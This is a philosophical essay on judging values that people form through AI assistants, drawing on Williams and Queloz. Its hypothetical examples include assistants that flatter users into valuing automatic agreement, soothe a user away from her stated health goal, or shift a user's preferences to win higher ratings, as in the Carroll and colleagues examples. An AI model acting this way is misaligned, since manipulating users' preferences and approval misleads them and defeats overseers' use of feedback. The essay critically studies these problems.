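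Prescott-Couch (2024), in *The Philosopher as Reverse-Engineer*, discusses what function the separation of powers might serve. Christoph Möllers holds that it eases the tension between collective self-determination, which the legislature and executive serve, and individual self-determination, which the courts serve. Someone designing an international court could start from those ideals without copying the three branches. Prescott-Couch finds this explanation illuminating, but points out that the designer would then have to say what self-determination is, an old-fashioned philosophical question that an account of functions does not answer.

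An assistant resembles a friend only loosely, much as the World Trade Organization resembles a parliament. A designer who copied a good friend's manners would make the assistant warm and quick to agree. If he instead asked what a friend's agreement does for people, he would find that it is useful because the friend is also able to say no. To keep that benefit, he has to make the assistant's agreement depend on the merits of the user's plan, whatever the assistant's manners.

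Queloz (2024), in *Précis*, recommends changing the assumptions of a state-of-nature model to find out when a practice has a point and when it loses it. He adds that a genealogy can give people a reason against changing a practice, because features that look useless sometimes serve a purpose. For example, waiting a day for a friend's reply is a nuisance, but it may give a person time to reconsider her plan.

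Williams doubted that anyone could use genealogy to choose concepts in advance. Queloz reports that Williams accepted that people can look back and judge whether a set of concepts has helped them to live, but thought that only history shows how people will fill in a new concept, what unintended uses they will find for it, and what new needs it will allow them to express. Queloz describes his own book as mainly about understanding the concepts we have. Williams's doubt is serious for a company that wants to pick its users' values for them, but it matters less to someone who uses known needs to rule processes out. A designer can see that a process won't meet a known need even if she can't predict everything people would do with one that did.

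### The need condition

If the history of a future process is to give people a reason to keep a value, it must include a need that they care about and that the value serves. Three things have to be true of that need:

- People had it before the process began, or someone can identify it without relying on the process.
- They still have it.
- The value serves it better than the rivals do, including the option of doing without the value.

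The need must be independent of the value because of a restriction Queloz places on his method. An addressee can judge a value by almost anything she cares about, except concerns too closely tied to the value to offer an independent basis for judging it. For example, a user who checks whether she is right to value agreement by noticing how much she enjoys it is using the value to judge itself.

Queloz allows the need to be local, arising only in certain societies or periods. For example, people now need to tell real recordings from fabricated ones, and a designer can discover this without asking what an assistant has taught its users to want.

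The comparison with rivals comes from Queloz's earlier paper *How Genealogies Can Affect the Space of Reasons*, in which he counts a history as vindicatory only if it gives reasons to prefer a practice to its possible rivals, including abandoning it. If the history gives reasons neither for nor against, he calls the practice "rationally contingent", which is not a criticism. For example, users who have come to like answers in numbered lists may have no reason to prefer them to paragraphs, but they can go on enjoying the lists. A value that fails the need condition therefore gets no support from its history, but that doesn't debunk it.

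### Needs that the process creates

An assistant can create the need that it then serves. Imagine a woman who begins to ask an assistant about quarrels with her sister, because it answers at once and takes her side. After some months she has stopped consulting her friends and is out of practice at hearing objections. A decision now feels unsafe until the assistant has approved it. She needs its agreement in the sense that she is anxious and stuck without it, and the assistant meets this need every day. A company that surveyed her would find a strong need and a product that serves it well. (The three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues found a small change in where people were inclined to seek advice, which is at most the beginning of such a story.)

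Her need grew out of a much older need for reassurance, so it can't be dismissed just because the assistant produced it. Her situation is like that of villagers whose well is filled in by a company that then sells them bottled water. They were thirsty before the company came, and the bottled water does quench their thirst. The problem is that the company removed the well, which had made its product unnecessary.

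A fair comparison must therefore include the alternatives that the process displaced. The woman's friends might have told her that her sister had a point, and their support would have meant something when they gave it. If her friends met her need for reassurance better than automatic agreement does, the value she now places on agreement fails the need condition, however badly she would miss it.

Not every new need is suspect. Once people use assistants, they need to notice when an assistant has made something up, which follows from an old need for true information and a new circumstance. In his reply to the symposium, Queloz distinguishes instrumental needs like this one, which people have only because they want something else, from inner needs, which they have because of the kind of people they have become. A habit of checking the assistant's claims clearly serves the instrumental need.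 But users would no longer have that need if they gave up the assistant, so the process deserves credit only for fixing a problem it created.

Inner needs are harder to identify, because people could come to need an assistant's agreement. If someone has relied on an assistant since childhood, the designer can't compare her with an earlier self who didn't. The designer would have to identify the need in another way, for instance by looking at people who grew up without an assistant.

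Someone also has to describe the need, and others can dispute that description. Santarelli (2021), in *Between Problematization and Evaluation*, takes from the American philosopher John Dewey the idea that problems are both given and made. They are given because something in people's situation is unsettled, and made because groups with different interests struggle over how to define it. A company that sells assistants may describe loneliness as the lack of someone to talk to at any hour, while a town council may describe it as the lack of places to meet. Dewey also noticed that dominant groups dismiss other people's problems as selfishness, as patriarchal groups did when women demanded emancipation. If a company alone decides what its users need, it can satisfy the need condition too easily.

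### When the original need has gone

Genealogies that start from a state of nature argue from an imaginary community to a real one. Queloz sets out the argument in steps, which in outline are these:

1. In the imaginary community, certain needs and circumstances create a problem.
2. A practice would solve the problem, and such people could plausibly develop it.
3. Our own needs and circumstances are closely analogous.
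4. We therefore have some reason to keep our version of the practice.

Queloz calls the third step the "soft underbelly" of the argument, and the philosopher Nicholas Smyth had already attacked similar arguments at the same step. One of his targets was Philip Kitcher, who explained how morality arose in groups of 50 to 150 people. Members of such a group would meet repeatedly, so each had a strong interest in how their behaviour would affect later dealings. That interest is much weaker among strangers in a modern city, so morality may no longer have its original function, a change Smyth calls continuity failure.

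Queloz replies that Craig, Williams and Fricker avoid this problem. They describe needs in very general terms, derive them from needs that any human group must have, and take one concept at a time. The need for shared information arises because people are in different places at different times. That is plainly still true, so they don't have to assume that the need has survived since prehistory.

Smyth (2023), in *Purity and Practical Reason*, answers that a general enough description makes any two situations look alike. People in a state of nature need food, and hunting supplies it. We also need food and can make tools, and most of us live within half a day's walk of animals, yet hardly anyone in a rich society needs to hunt. Smyth proposes that the circumstances that made a practice likely in the model, described in the same detail, must also exist now. Hunting was likely because food was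 scarce and nobody else would provide it, and neither is true for most of us.

The need condition should adopt this stricter test. Knowledge and truthfulness pass it, but values that people form with AI may often fail it because the circumstances change so quickly. Suppose people come to admire brevity because their assistant charges by the word. The price then falls to almost nothing, so the need for brevity is gone, but they still admire it and think less of anyone who explains himself at length. A designer therefore has to check periodically that the need still exists, however clear it was at the start.

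### Models and ordinary history

To find out whether the circumstances still hold, we have to study our own society in detail. Smyth's collapse objection is that once we have done so, the model has nothing left to contribute, because a genealogy realistic enough to trust turns into ordinary empirical history. He would start with a real practice, look for evidence that it exists largely because of some effect it has, and identify the feedback mechanism through which the effect sustains the practice. People have reason to support or oppose the practice depending on whether they would value the effect or object to it if fully informed.

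Smyth tells a cautionary tale about Elfworld, where two hundred elves of five colours take turns at every job and do all of them badly. Then one elf suggests assigning jobs by colour, so that the green elves hunt and fish, the red ones raise the children, the brown ones heal the sick, and so on. Everybody becomes skilled, and the elves prosper. Real societies also need a division of labour and contain people of different colours, so by the same reasoning we ought to be grateful for racial concepts. Smyth intends this conclusion to be absurd and offensive. He says we can reject it because people have studied the actual history. Charles Mills, for example, argued from historical sources that racial concepts served to rationalise European exploitation.

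Comparing rivals would have prevented the elves' story from justifying anything, since the elves could have divided the work by aptitude and become at least as skilled. The story would still fail as an explanation, because it is wrong about what racial concepts have done in the real world, and no amount of thinking about elves would reveal that.

Other critics also doubt that the fiction is necessary. Hannon, in the review *The Practical Origins of Ideas, by Matthieu Queloz*, agrees that philosophers should ask what concepts are for, but thinks they can answer that question and improve the concepts without telling a story about origins. Prescott-Couch points to Charles Beitz, who held that the concept of human rights marks out matters serious enough to justify international action. Beitz reached this view by examining present practice, without imagining a state of nature.

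As Queloz reports it, Roth (2024) worries in *Made or Found?* that reverse-engineering a concept means ignoring its actual past and considering only what it does for permanent human needs. Queloz answers that the fiction and the history are two phases of one method, as in Williams's book.

Smyth's argument is stronger for a process that is already running. A developer who trains on ratings can inspect the feedback mechanism directly, and those records are better evidence than an imaginary community. But a process that hasn't been built yet has no records, and Smyth allows that models might help where we know little of the history. A designer can use a model to specify which need the process should serve and in what circumstances, then replace the model with evidence as it comes in.

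Smyth also warns that an attractive story can distort the later investigation by giving people unwarranted confidence in a hypothesis. A designer could reduce this risk by writing down beforehand which findings would show the story was wrong.

### Whose needs, and which ones

Smyth asks what reason Hume's genealogy of property gives an enslaved person to support property rights, when they make him somebody's property and leave his basic needs unmet. Telling him that he shares in the general stability would be hollow.

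Queloz concedes in his earlier paper that genealogies often give reasons to a group first and to its members only indirectly. His three-place model handles this better because it includes the person to whom a genealogy is addressed. The history of property can vindicate it for a slave owner without vindicating it for the person he owns. Anyone who calls a value vindicated should therefore say for whom. For example, if an assistant taught office workers to value answering every message immediately, this might serve a need of their employer's but none of their own.

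Misak (2024), in *The Standards Problem in Conceptual Engineering*, asks how anyone is to decide what counts as a need when people disagree. Some say that a political community needs a homogeneous population, and others think this a dangerous mistake. Queloz leaves the decision to the addressee's own values. That works for a conversation with one person, but a company with millions of users may have to choose a single design for people who disagree. (An addressee whose values the assistant has already shaped is a further problem, which falls under the power condition.)

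Misak draws on the pragmatist Charles Sanders Peirce, who held that a true belief is one that would stand up to all evidence and argument. People who aim at such beliefs have reason to take everyone's experience seriously, especially that of people others have ignored. A company that followed the advice would talk to the people who gave up on its assistant as well as those who stayed, though this would not settle every dispute about needs.

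Even when people agree about a need, they may not be able to infer from it which value to adopt. Prescott-Couch observes that any commonly accepted rules will help people coordinate and avoid conflict, so the need for coordination cannot show which rules are just. An assistant that taught everyone the same way of settling arguments would meet that need even if the method always favoured whoever spoke first.

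Queloz replies that he wants to explain the concepts we have, not to specify the content of new ones. This is a fair reply for a philosopher, but it doesn't help a designer, who must name a need specific enough to favour one value over its rivals. Prescott-Couch adds that anyone who named such a need for the whole of justice or morality would treat them as tools for satisfying needs. That is a controversial moral theory, so it can't serve as a neutral method for designing values. The need condition is safer with narrower values, such as frank correction.

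Looking at narrow values one at a time also has a drawback. Prescott-Couch notes that some concepts are useful only as part of something larger, as a Marxist concept of work might be useful only within a Marxist theory of exploitation. Values can depend on each other in a similar way. Frank correction may help a beginner who also gets encouragement but demoralize one who doesn't, so a designer who tests each value alone could misjudge both frankness and encouragement.

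### Useful values that are wrong

Prescott-Couch also describes a community that values praying to Jesus Christ for its own sake. The practice fits all its members' other beliefs, consoles them and makes them charitable. Without it, they would be selfish and quarrelsome. On Williams's account, prayer would then have intrinsic value. Prescott-Couch finds this implausible, because the value of such prayer seems to depend on whether there is a Jesus Christ. Misak recalls a similar objection by the philosopher Frank Ramsey to judging a belief in hell by whether it satisfies the believer. Ramsey said that if there is no hell, people who believe in it needlessly miss chances to enjoy themselves.

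Queloz answers by separating the standpoint of someone explaining a value from that of someone who holds it. An ethnographer can explain why it is useful for a community to value prayer in itself, and still deny that prayer has that value. People examining their own values step back in the same way to look for an explanation, and if they find a good one, they can return to the value with more confidence. A woman who learns why her community needs truthfulness stops doubting her existing reason not to lie to her friend, but she doesn't gain an additional one.

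That describes well how a genealogy can support a value without changing what people value about it. But it doesn't establish that the value is correct. Queloz accepts that a practice which serves a need may do more harm than good, so meeting the need condition is not enough. For example, an assistant might teach anxious people to value hearing that their symptoms are nothing to worry about. They needed comfort before they had the assistant and still do, and perhaps nothing else comforts them as well, but whether they should value that reassurance depends on whether they are ill.

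### Designing for a flattering history

A company that expected people to judge it by its history might try to produce one that sounds good. Most crudely, it could say that it made its assistant frank because users needed the truth, and leave out the cancelled subscriptions. Santarelli discusses this danger in connection with Hans Joas's history of human rights, which aims to strengthen people's attachment to those rights. Santarelli warns that such a history becomes wishful thinking or a weapon in a culture war if it hides the impure parts of a value's past. Users who trust a value because of a doctored history may also lose that trust when they learn what was left out. Outsiders with access to the company's records could check for omissions.

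A company could also tell a story that is true throughout but choose the need it starts from only after users have acquired the value. Almost any value serves some need, so an imaginative writer can find one that fits. To prevent this, the company could list the need, the people who have it and the rival ways of meeting it before the process begins, and give the list to someone outside the company.

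A third method is to train the assistant to give whatever account of its own influence users find most reassuring. Reassurance isn't enough to vindicate a value. Although Queloz often writes about how an addressee experiences a genealogy, his conditional result also requires that the value serve a need she cares about. She decides whether she cares about the need, but her feeling reassured doesn't make the value serve it. If the account is wrong about whether it does, the account makes her more confident in the value without giving her a reason to be.

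A company may also want a value to have a good history and get one by building a good process. Suppose it asks people what they need, compares the value with rival values, and takes care not to drive those rivals out, because it hopes to publish an impressive record. Its users benefit from these steps whatever its motive.

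## Whether both the earlier and the later outlook can accept the change

A value can serve a need people had all along and still be one they would have refused at the start. Suppose a man who confides only in his wife gradually gets used to telling an assistant everything, and after two years he values doing so. He always needed someone to understand him, and the assistant is there at hours when nobody else is. At the start he would have called the change a loss of privacy, but now he calls it openness. He approves of the change, but he is judging it by the outlook it gave him.

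The transition condition deals with cases like his. The idea behind it comes from Williams's (2000) lecture *Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline*, which argues that philosophers should care about history. Williams defended truthfulness by tracing it to a need, but in this lecture he discusses how one outlook, which can be a scientific theory or a whole body of ideas about how to live, replaced another. He calls an explanation of the change "vindicatory" if the later outlook can make sense of itself, the earlier outlook and the change between them in terms that give the holders of both outlooks reason to recognise the change as an improvement.

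### Winning without winning an argument

Changes in science often pass this test. A later theory usually explains the observations that supported the earlier one, and the earlier one is often a special case of it. Einstein's physics, for instance, predicts almost exactly what Newton's does for objects at ordinary speeds, so it explains why Newton's theory worked so well. It also accounted for an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's followers had tried to explain for decades, so they had reason by their own standards to think Einstein's theory was better. Williams says that a crisis in science is a crisis of explanation, in which people largely agree on what would count as an explanation.

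Williams's contrasting example is the victory of liberalism over the ancien régime, the order of monarchy and inherited rank that preceded it in Europe. Liberals have arguments for equal rights and against hierarchy. But arguing in this way is itself part of the liberal outlook, and explaining how liberalism prevailed partly means explaining how people came to find such arguments convincing. Williams says the liberals did not necessarily win an argument with their opponents. To do that, they would have needed to share some aim with them, such as freedom or reason, which liberal ideas served better. He sees little sign that the two sides shared one until late in the process. The crises that brought down the old order were crises of confidence or legitimacy, in which people stopped accepting the grounds on which others ruled them.

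Without a vindicatory explanation, liberals can still call the ancien régime wrong, but they are only saying that it fails by arguments designed to make such outlooks fail, and Williams doubts whether that is worth saying at all.

Williams made the point more vividly in a reply to the philosopher Thomas Nagel, which *Does Philosophy Have a Vindicatory History?* (Queloz, 2017) describes. Nagel had written that to reason is to think in ways that anyone looking over one's shoulder ought to recognise as correct. Williams imagined Louis XIV looking over Nagel's shoulder while Nagel reasoned as a liberal. The king would not recognise the reasoning as correct, and Williams asked whether he ought to. Anyone who says yes has to explain why Louis, along with most people who ever lived, failed to see what reason required.

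### Discovery, progress and change

Queloz distinguishes three kinds of history that an outlook can have:

- In a history of discovery, people came to use a concept because they were sensitive to truths about the thing it describes. We think in terms of electrons because our instruments respond to electrons.
- In a history of progress, the holders of the earlier and the later outlook could both recognise each change as rational, whether or not anyone discovered anything.
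- In a history of change, one outlook replaced another without any shared standard by which it was better.

If an idea was discovered, we should also be able to explain why other people missed it. The ancient Greeks didn't know about electrons because they lacked the equipment, but we have no comparable explanation for why they didn't arrive at human rights. This is one reason Queloz, following Williams, doubts that our ethical ideas were discovered.

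Nobody has an instrument that responds to the merit of a value, so people who form values with an assistant are unlikely to do so by detecting their merit. But those values could have a history of progress. In the hypothetical company whose users came to value frank correction, the users already disliked the consequences of their own mistakes before they had the assistant. They also resented correction, and they can now explain that this was because they felt the discomfort before the benefit. A newcomer who still resents correction can accept this explanation, because she wants to avoid mistakes too.

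The users who came to value agreement might say that they used to judge themselves too harshly and have learnt to be kinder. Some newcomers do judge themselves too harshly, and they have reason to see kindness as an improvement. But newcomers also want to know whether their plans are any good, and they can't learn that from automatic agreement. The users who value agreement could reply that they no longer care about that. This describes the change accurately, but it gives no reason to welcome the change to a newcomer who does care.

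### Many small steps

Each release of an assistant may change its users only slightly, which raises a question that Queloz notices and Williams does not answer. Suppose the holders of outlooks A and B both accept the change from A to B, and the holders of B and C both accept the change from B to C. Must the holders of A and C also accept the change from A to C? Queloz thinks Williams's talk of progress suggests they must.

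Preferences, at least, don't always add up in this way. For example, a company might be able to set how readily its assistant agrees, on a scale from 0 to 10. Users might prefer an assistant one point more agreeable than the one they are used to, and score other settings one point lower for each step away from that ideal. A user accustomed to setting 0 would then give setting 1 a score of 0, setting 0 a score of −1 and setting 5 a score of −4.

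The company raises the setting by one point with each release, and people get used to each setting in turn. Both before and after every release, they prefer the new setting to the old one. After five releases they also think that 5 is much better than 0. But by the outlook they started with, 5 scores −4 and 0 scores −1, so the five changes together made things worse. A company that only compared each release with the next would not notice this loss.

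A person with the earlier outlook can follow a chain of good reasons to a conclusion he would at first have rejected. So a company whose users' outlook has changed a lot should be able to take a newcomer through the whole argument. If it can only report that users liked each step, it has not shown that the change was an improvement by the standards of the earlier outlook.

### Holding a value without such a history

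Williams thinks liberals can keep their confidence after learning that their outlook has no vindicatory history. Rorty recommended that they respond with irony, acting on liberal ideas while admitting, in reflective moments, that they merely happen to hold them. Williams thinks this solves a problem that doesn't exist, because people feel disappointed only if they imagine that they ought to choose among all possible outlooks from no particular point of view, which nobody can do. The same history produced both liberalism and liberals, and they can accept the outlook as theirs because of that history. Some of their convictions, such as the belief that every human being deserves equal consideration, are "simply there", with nothing more basic to justify them.

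If Williams is right, a value doesn't need this kind of history, so the transition condition cannot serve as a veto. Such a veto would have counted against equal rights, because Louis XIV had no reason to welcome them. Meeting the condition gives people on both sides of a change a reason to trust the resulting value, but failing it doesn't debunk the value, just as failing the need condition doesn't.

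This reassurance is too generous, however, for a value that a company produced within two years. The agreeable users could also say that one history made both them and their outlook. Queloz suggests a test to distinguish between people who can say this. Even when a history does not vindicate a value, people can ask whether they remain confident in the value after learning it. If they do, the history has at least cleared the value of suspicion, which Queloz calls negative vindication. Someone who supports liberalism only because he thinks universal reason led people to it will fail the test, while someone who supports it without that belief may pass. Agreeable users who thought their assistant had judged their plans are likely to fail.

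Williams also points out that we can identify with the past that led to our outlook, because we accept where it led, but not in the same way with a future that gives up our central convictions. We might understand how people could get there, but we would see it only as decline or loss. A designer can therefore expect people to approve in advance only of changes that preserve some version of what they care about most, though she will find it much easier to get their approval afterwards.

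### The contrast between ethics and science

Srinivasan argues in *Whistling a Thin Tune* that Williams holds ethics to a higher standard than science. Williams compares a scientific theory with its close ancestors, which amounts to a weak version of his test, where an outlook passes if the holders of at least one rival had reason to accept the change. But he compares liberalism with the ancien régime and treats one failure as decisive. This is a strong version of the test, where the holders of every rival, past or present, must have reason to accept the change.

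If we apply the same test to science and ethics, the contrast between them largely disappears. Many people have held religious or magical outlooks that gave them no reason to welcome modern science, so science fails the strong version. Liberals who supported empire presumably had reason to accept the anti-imperialist liberalism that replaced theirs, so a change in ethics can pass the weak version. Srinivasan borrows another example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who imagined the philosopher G. E. Moore meeting a king who was taught from childhood that the world began with him. Moore might change the king's mind, but only by getting him to see the world differently, which Wittgenstein calls a kind of conversion.

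Williams did limit his remark about agreement on explanations to science since the eighteenth century, which answers part of the charge. He set no such limit on ethics, though, and there the criticism seems right. The transition condition avoids the problem by asking about the outlook that a change actually replaced. A new value doesn't have to satisfy every rival, and its defenders can't pick whichever predecessor would have approved. In full, the condition requires that

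- people who hold the later outlook can explain why they used to think differently;
- their explanation appeals to something that the holders of the earlier outlook already cared about;
- it covers the whole distance between the two outlooks, however many steps there were.

Srinivasan raises a deeper doubt about why people with a correct outlook should need the agreement of those who lack it. According to externalism, a belief can count as knowledge if the way someone formed it does in fact track the truth, even if she can't show this to someone who disagrees. People raised to regard everyone as equals could then know that they are right and think themselves lucky in their upbringing. Srinivasan acknowledges that this reasoning is circular. She finds it more respectable when an outlook also explains why other people don't share it, but many religious outlooks can do that too. She aims to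 show how the externalist reply works and that Williams dismissed it too quickly, but she does not defend it.

She adds that even a conversion can be rational. Someone may be unable to see what was wrong with his earlier view until he has new experiences or more empathy, which he could not have gained by inference from his old beliefs. A man who has never had a close friend may see no reason to want one. If conversations with an assistant helped him make a friend, his life might be much better in a way he could not have recognised beforehand. The transition condition will miss some such improvements, which is another reason not to use it as a veto.

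Externalism has a practical drawback for a designer, though. The frank users and the agreeable users can both call themselves lucky. If frank correction is the better value, only the frank users are right, but the designer was hoping the history would help her find out which value is better.

### Giving every outlook a veto

The same problem arises in the mathematics of training AI systems. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant has learnt in training that soothing people's worries about their health satisfies them more than constantly encouraging them to eat well. It soothes Alice, who goes on eating badly and ends up truly satisfied, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she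 made the request.

In the usual model of such a task, the system acts, the world changes, and one fixed function scores each step. Carroll and colleagues add a variable, θ, for the person's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects her scores. Each θ has its own scoring function, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the world. The same step can therefore score well under one outlook and badly under another, and someone has to decide which score to use.

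In one of their examples, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, and he gives −100 to the first one that the system shows him. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives +100 to each one after that. If the system adds up the scores that Bob gives at the time, converting him pays off by the third step. If only his final outlook counts, it pays off at once. Carroll and colleagues think that standard training on people's ratings resembles this last arrangement, because people rate an answer after they have read it. (The reflective endorsement that Kanwal and Tran require is likewise more than approval at the end.)

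Counting only the initial outlook has the opposite fault. If a man who starts using a therapy chatbot endorses his own unhealthy habits of thought, the chatbot will keep encouraging them, even if he would have questioned them later.

Carroll and colleagues therefore consider a rule that gives every outlook a veto. Let π be a policy, meaning the system's whole way of acting, and let π₀ be the policy of doing nothing. The policy π is "unambiguously desirable" if

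EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ,

where EU_θ is the total score to expect from a policy if a person in cognitive state θ does all the scoring. From the policies that pass, the designer chooses one that no other passing policy beats. To beat it, another policy would have to score at least as well by every outlook and better by at least one.

Suppose that the hypothetical company is deciding what sort of assistant to build, and that people would score the options as follows before and after the change:

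| Option | Early outlook | Late outlook |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction | 0 | 0 |
| Frank correction | +1 | +3 |
| Agreement | −2 | +4 |

A company that uses only the late outlook will choose agreement, which scores 4, over frank correction, which scores 3. The rule excludes agreement because it scores −2 by the early outlook, below the 0 for inaction. The rule selects frank correction because it scores higher than inaction by both outlooks.

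Adding up each row would also favour frank correction here, by 4 to 2. But if the late users came to like agreement enough to give it +8, it would win with a total of 6. The rule would still exclude it because the early users object, which is an advantage when the assistant can influence the late score.

### Why the rule favours inaction

Doing nothing always passes the rule, because the rule only requires a policy to be at least as good as doing nothing. Any other policy fails if even one outlook that the person could come to hold rates it slightly worse. If the late outlook gave frank correction −1 instead of +3, only doing nothing would pass.

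In three of the four examples that Carroll and colleagues compare, the rule requires the system to do nothing. In one, an AI personal trainer has a user who wants to be nudged to exercise when he is energetic but left alone when he is tired, so the trainer leaves him alone. Another, adapted from Parfit, concerns Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would be unhappy if he became one. The rule forbids his assistant from motivating him to write because of the regret he would feel later. In the fourth example, a recommender system shows people ordinary news and avoids clickbait. Carroll and colleagues concede that the rule is very cautious, and suggest that where it permits only inaction, developers might ask whether to build the system at all.

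The rule also gives a veto to people who may never exist, since it counts every cognitive state that some policy could produce. Suppose the score of −1 for frank correction comes from users whom an agreeable assistant has taught to hate criticism. If the company builds the frank assistant, such users may never exist, yet their objection still rules it out. The transition condition would take into account only the outlook people had before they used the frank assistant and the one they acquired by using it.

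It is also not always clear what would count as doing nothing, as Carroll and colleagues admit. For people who already rely on an assistant, it could mean switching the assistant off or leaving it as it is, and they would score those two options very differently.

### Reasons and rankings

The rule compares scores, whereas Williams asks what each side has reason to recognise. A person can give a change a high score without having reason to accept it, or a low score when he does have reason to accept it.

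Suppose an early user scores frank correction −1 because he hates hearing that he is wrong. Under the rule, his score alone excludes it. But he also hates losing money, and last month he lost some through a mistake that a frank assistant would have caught. His existing dislike of losing money gives him a reason to see the change as an improvement, even if he hasn't made the connection.

*Williams, History, and ‘the Impurity of Philosophy’* explains how this can happen by quoting another of Williams's essays. Historians can make sense of the passage from one system of ideas to the next partly because the earlier system "was in fact not fully coherent, but was under tension". Moran, who wrote the paper, connects this with Nietzsche's account of punishment, a practice that developed out of conflicting purposes that people never reconciled. Someone whose outlook contains such a conflict can have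 reason to accept a change that resolves it, even though he would not have asked for it. The user who hates both correction and mistakes is in this position. A few aristocrats under the ancien régime may have been too, and if so, the liberals did win an argument with them.

A score can also be higher than a person's reasons would support. If a company's first customers already liked agreement, an assistant that agrees automatically might score +2 by the early outlook and +4 by the later one, and the rule would allow it. But some of those customers may like agreement because they mistake it for a judgement of their plans. They want that judgement, so they have a reason to reject the assistant, whatever score they give it now.

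Carroll and colleagues recognise this difficulty. The cognitive states in their model mix a person's values with her false beliefs and passing moods, because current methods of learning from people's feedback do not separate them. They mention that everything could be scored as the person would score it if her beliefs were correct, which would bring the rule closer to Williams's test. They also say that a person in their model cannot object directly to a change in her own preferences; she can only give low scores to what the system does.

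Reasons are harder to measure than scores, so a company could claim that its users have reason to accept whatever it already planned to do. To be credible, it would have to name an aim that people had before they used the assistant and explain how the change serves that aim. It could then give the full explanation to people who have never used the assistant. Long-standing users are less suitable because they may not clearly remember what they used to want. If most of the people asked still saw no improvement after thinking it over, that would count against the company's claim, but would not disprove it, because people sometimes fail to see a good reason.

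The result for the man who now tells his assistant everything depends on why he valued privacy. If he feared gossip, and the assistant keeps what he tells it confidential, he can give a reason he would have accepted two years ago. If he thought some things should stay between husband and wife, no assurance about confidentiality would have persuaded him. He would have to point to something else he cared about at the time, such as not burdening his wife with every worry, and show that it mattered more to him than keeping those things within the marriage.

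## Whether acceptance counts when the AI helped to produce it

Suppose critics attack the company that runs the agreeable assistant, and the company responds with a survey in which nine in ten users say that the assistant is good for them and that the company should keep running it as it does. These users have used the assistant daily for two years. Many of them learnt to like agreement from using it, and they are judging it by that preference. The company is therefore defending its influence over users by citing approval that its influence helped to produce.

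Williams considered the same problem for governments. In *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, Aytac (2022) traces his answer through two books. In *Truth and Truthfulness*, Williams considers disadvantaged people who accept that their society is just because their instructors taught them so, and who begin to wonder whether to believe the instructors. The instructors owe their authority to the system, so anyone who trusts them because of that authority is already assuming that the system is just. They also have a position to protect, which explains why they would teach this even if it were false. Under Williams's critical theory test, if a person finds that her only reason for accepting a moral claim is that somebody's power made her accept it, she has "no reason to go on accepting it".

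Williams describes the test as part of a theory of error. Like the discovery about the Napoleon pill, the test removes the support for a belief without showing that the belief is false.

Williams used the test again in his posthumous work on legitimacy. A tyrant can keep order by terrorising people, but terror is part of what they wanted politics to protect them from. Williams therefore requires a state to offer each of its subjects an acceptable justification of its power. Since a state can also use its schools and media to get people to accept its justification, he adds that acceptance does not count if the coercive power being justified produced it.

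### Whose power, over whom, and for what

The power condition applies this to values that people form with AI. Acceptance of a value does not count in favour of a power if that power alone produced the acceptance. The condition applies only when the power that produced the acceptance is also the one that now benefits from it. If an assistant teaches its users to value bluntness, they may think better of their blunt doctor. The doctor didn't teach them to value bluntness, so their approval of him isn't circular, though it may be mistaken for other reasons. Their approval of the assistant is circular if it rests only on the value the assistant taught them.

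Williams wants power to be justified to everyone subject to it, and an assistant affects some people who never use it. When a woman asks whether her husband is selfish and the assistant says yes, the answer affects him too, but a survey of users would leave him out.

People pick up many preferences from an assistant that do nothing to justify anyone's power, such as a liking for numbered lists, so the condition does not apply to them. A liking for agreement is different, because a user who has it will probably rate an agreeable assistant highly, renew her subscription and oppose rules that would change the assistant.

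With the word "sole", the test does not condemn all education. Newey (2019), in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loops*, objects that schools may also use compulsion to teach Boyle's Law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, and nobody thinks this makes it wrong to accept the law. But a pupil can squeeze the air in a sealed syringe and feel the pressure rise, so the school's power may be the whole cause of her belief without being her only reason for it. A user who learnt from an assistant to value frank correction is in the pupil's position if correction has since saved her from mistakes she can recognise for herself. If she knows of those mistakes only because the assistant reported them, she is in the position of the people who had only their instructors' word.

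A better way to read "sole" is to set aside every reason that depends on trusting the assistant and see what remains. The approval counts for a little if a weak reason remains, and for nothing if no reason does, however many other influences contributed to it. A literal reading would let every company pass, because its users are always influenced by something besides the assistant, such as friends, jobs or newspapers.

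Newey also takes the test to depend on what people would accept if nobody had used force or propaganda on them, and doubts that this has a clear answer. A citizen whom the state indoctrinated as a child might have rejected the regime without the indoctrination, or might have supported it anyway. The same uncertainty arises for the user, who might have gone to a rival assistant or to none. Williams's wording in *Truth and Truthfulness* avoids much of this difficulty because it concerns the reasons a person has now, which she can examine without knowing how she would otherwise have turned out.

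Newey's other point is harder to answer. He thinks people's existing politics determine whether they see somebody's acceptance as genuine. People who like the company will probably trust its survey, and its critics will call the result manufactured.

### Persuasion without force

An assistant probably does not exercise coercive power at all. A state can take a child from parents who refuse to send her to school, whereas most people who talk to an assistant do so because they want to, and they can stop.

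Aytac distinguishes two senses of coercion in Williams. The narrow sense covers violence, threats and other deliberate pressure. The broad sense also covers institutions that unintentionally limit people's opportunities, and it can include keeping someone from hearing of other options. An assistant that never mentions the alternatives comes close to coercion in the broad sense if its users get most of their information from it. Users are also less free than they appear if their employer requires them to use the assistant, or if they would lose years of stored conversations by leaving. But someone who can close the chat and ask her sister is not coerced in either sense.

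Another reason Williams was careful with the word "power" is that even the most rational discussion depends partly on emotion, charisma and social status. Queloz quotes his remark that "everything is, if you like, persuasion". A rule against every belief that somebody's power helped to form would therefore exclude far too much. People still have to distinguish acceptable persuasion from unacceptable. Williams compared this to deciding who can speak, how and when, which is a practical and ethical task rather than a technical one "like clearing a radio channel of static". Queloz adds that a society has to keep renegotiating which persuasion is acceptable in light of its other values.

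An engineer can usefully measure how often an assistant changes people's minds and how often it omits the best counterargument, but these measurements can't determine how much omission is acceptable. If the developer alone decides that, it is using its power over users to decide which uses of that power are legitimate.

Where an assistant's persuasion is not coercive, the test from Williams's later work doesn't strictly apply. The earlier version still does, because it refers to "somebody's power" and the fault it identifies is circular reasoning. A user whose approval fails this earlier test is not necessarily a victim of domination, and her life with the assistant may be going well, but her approval can't serve as evidence in favour of the power that produced it. Similarly, readers may have learnt to enjoy long sentences from a novelist's books. Their enjoyment is real, but it is poor evidence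 that long sentences are better. This matters little in the novelist's case, because she has no authority over her readers, but it matters more when a company cites its users' approval to argue against regulation.

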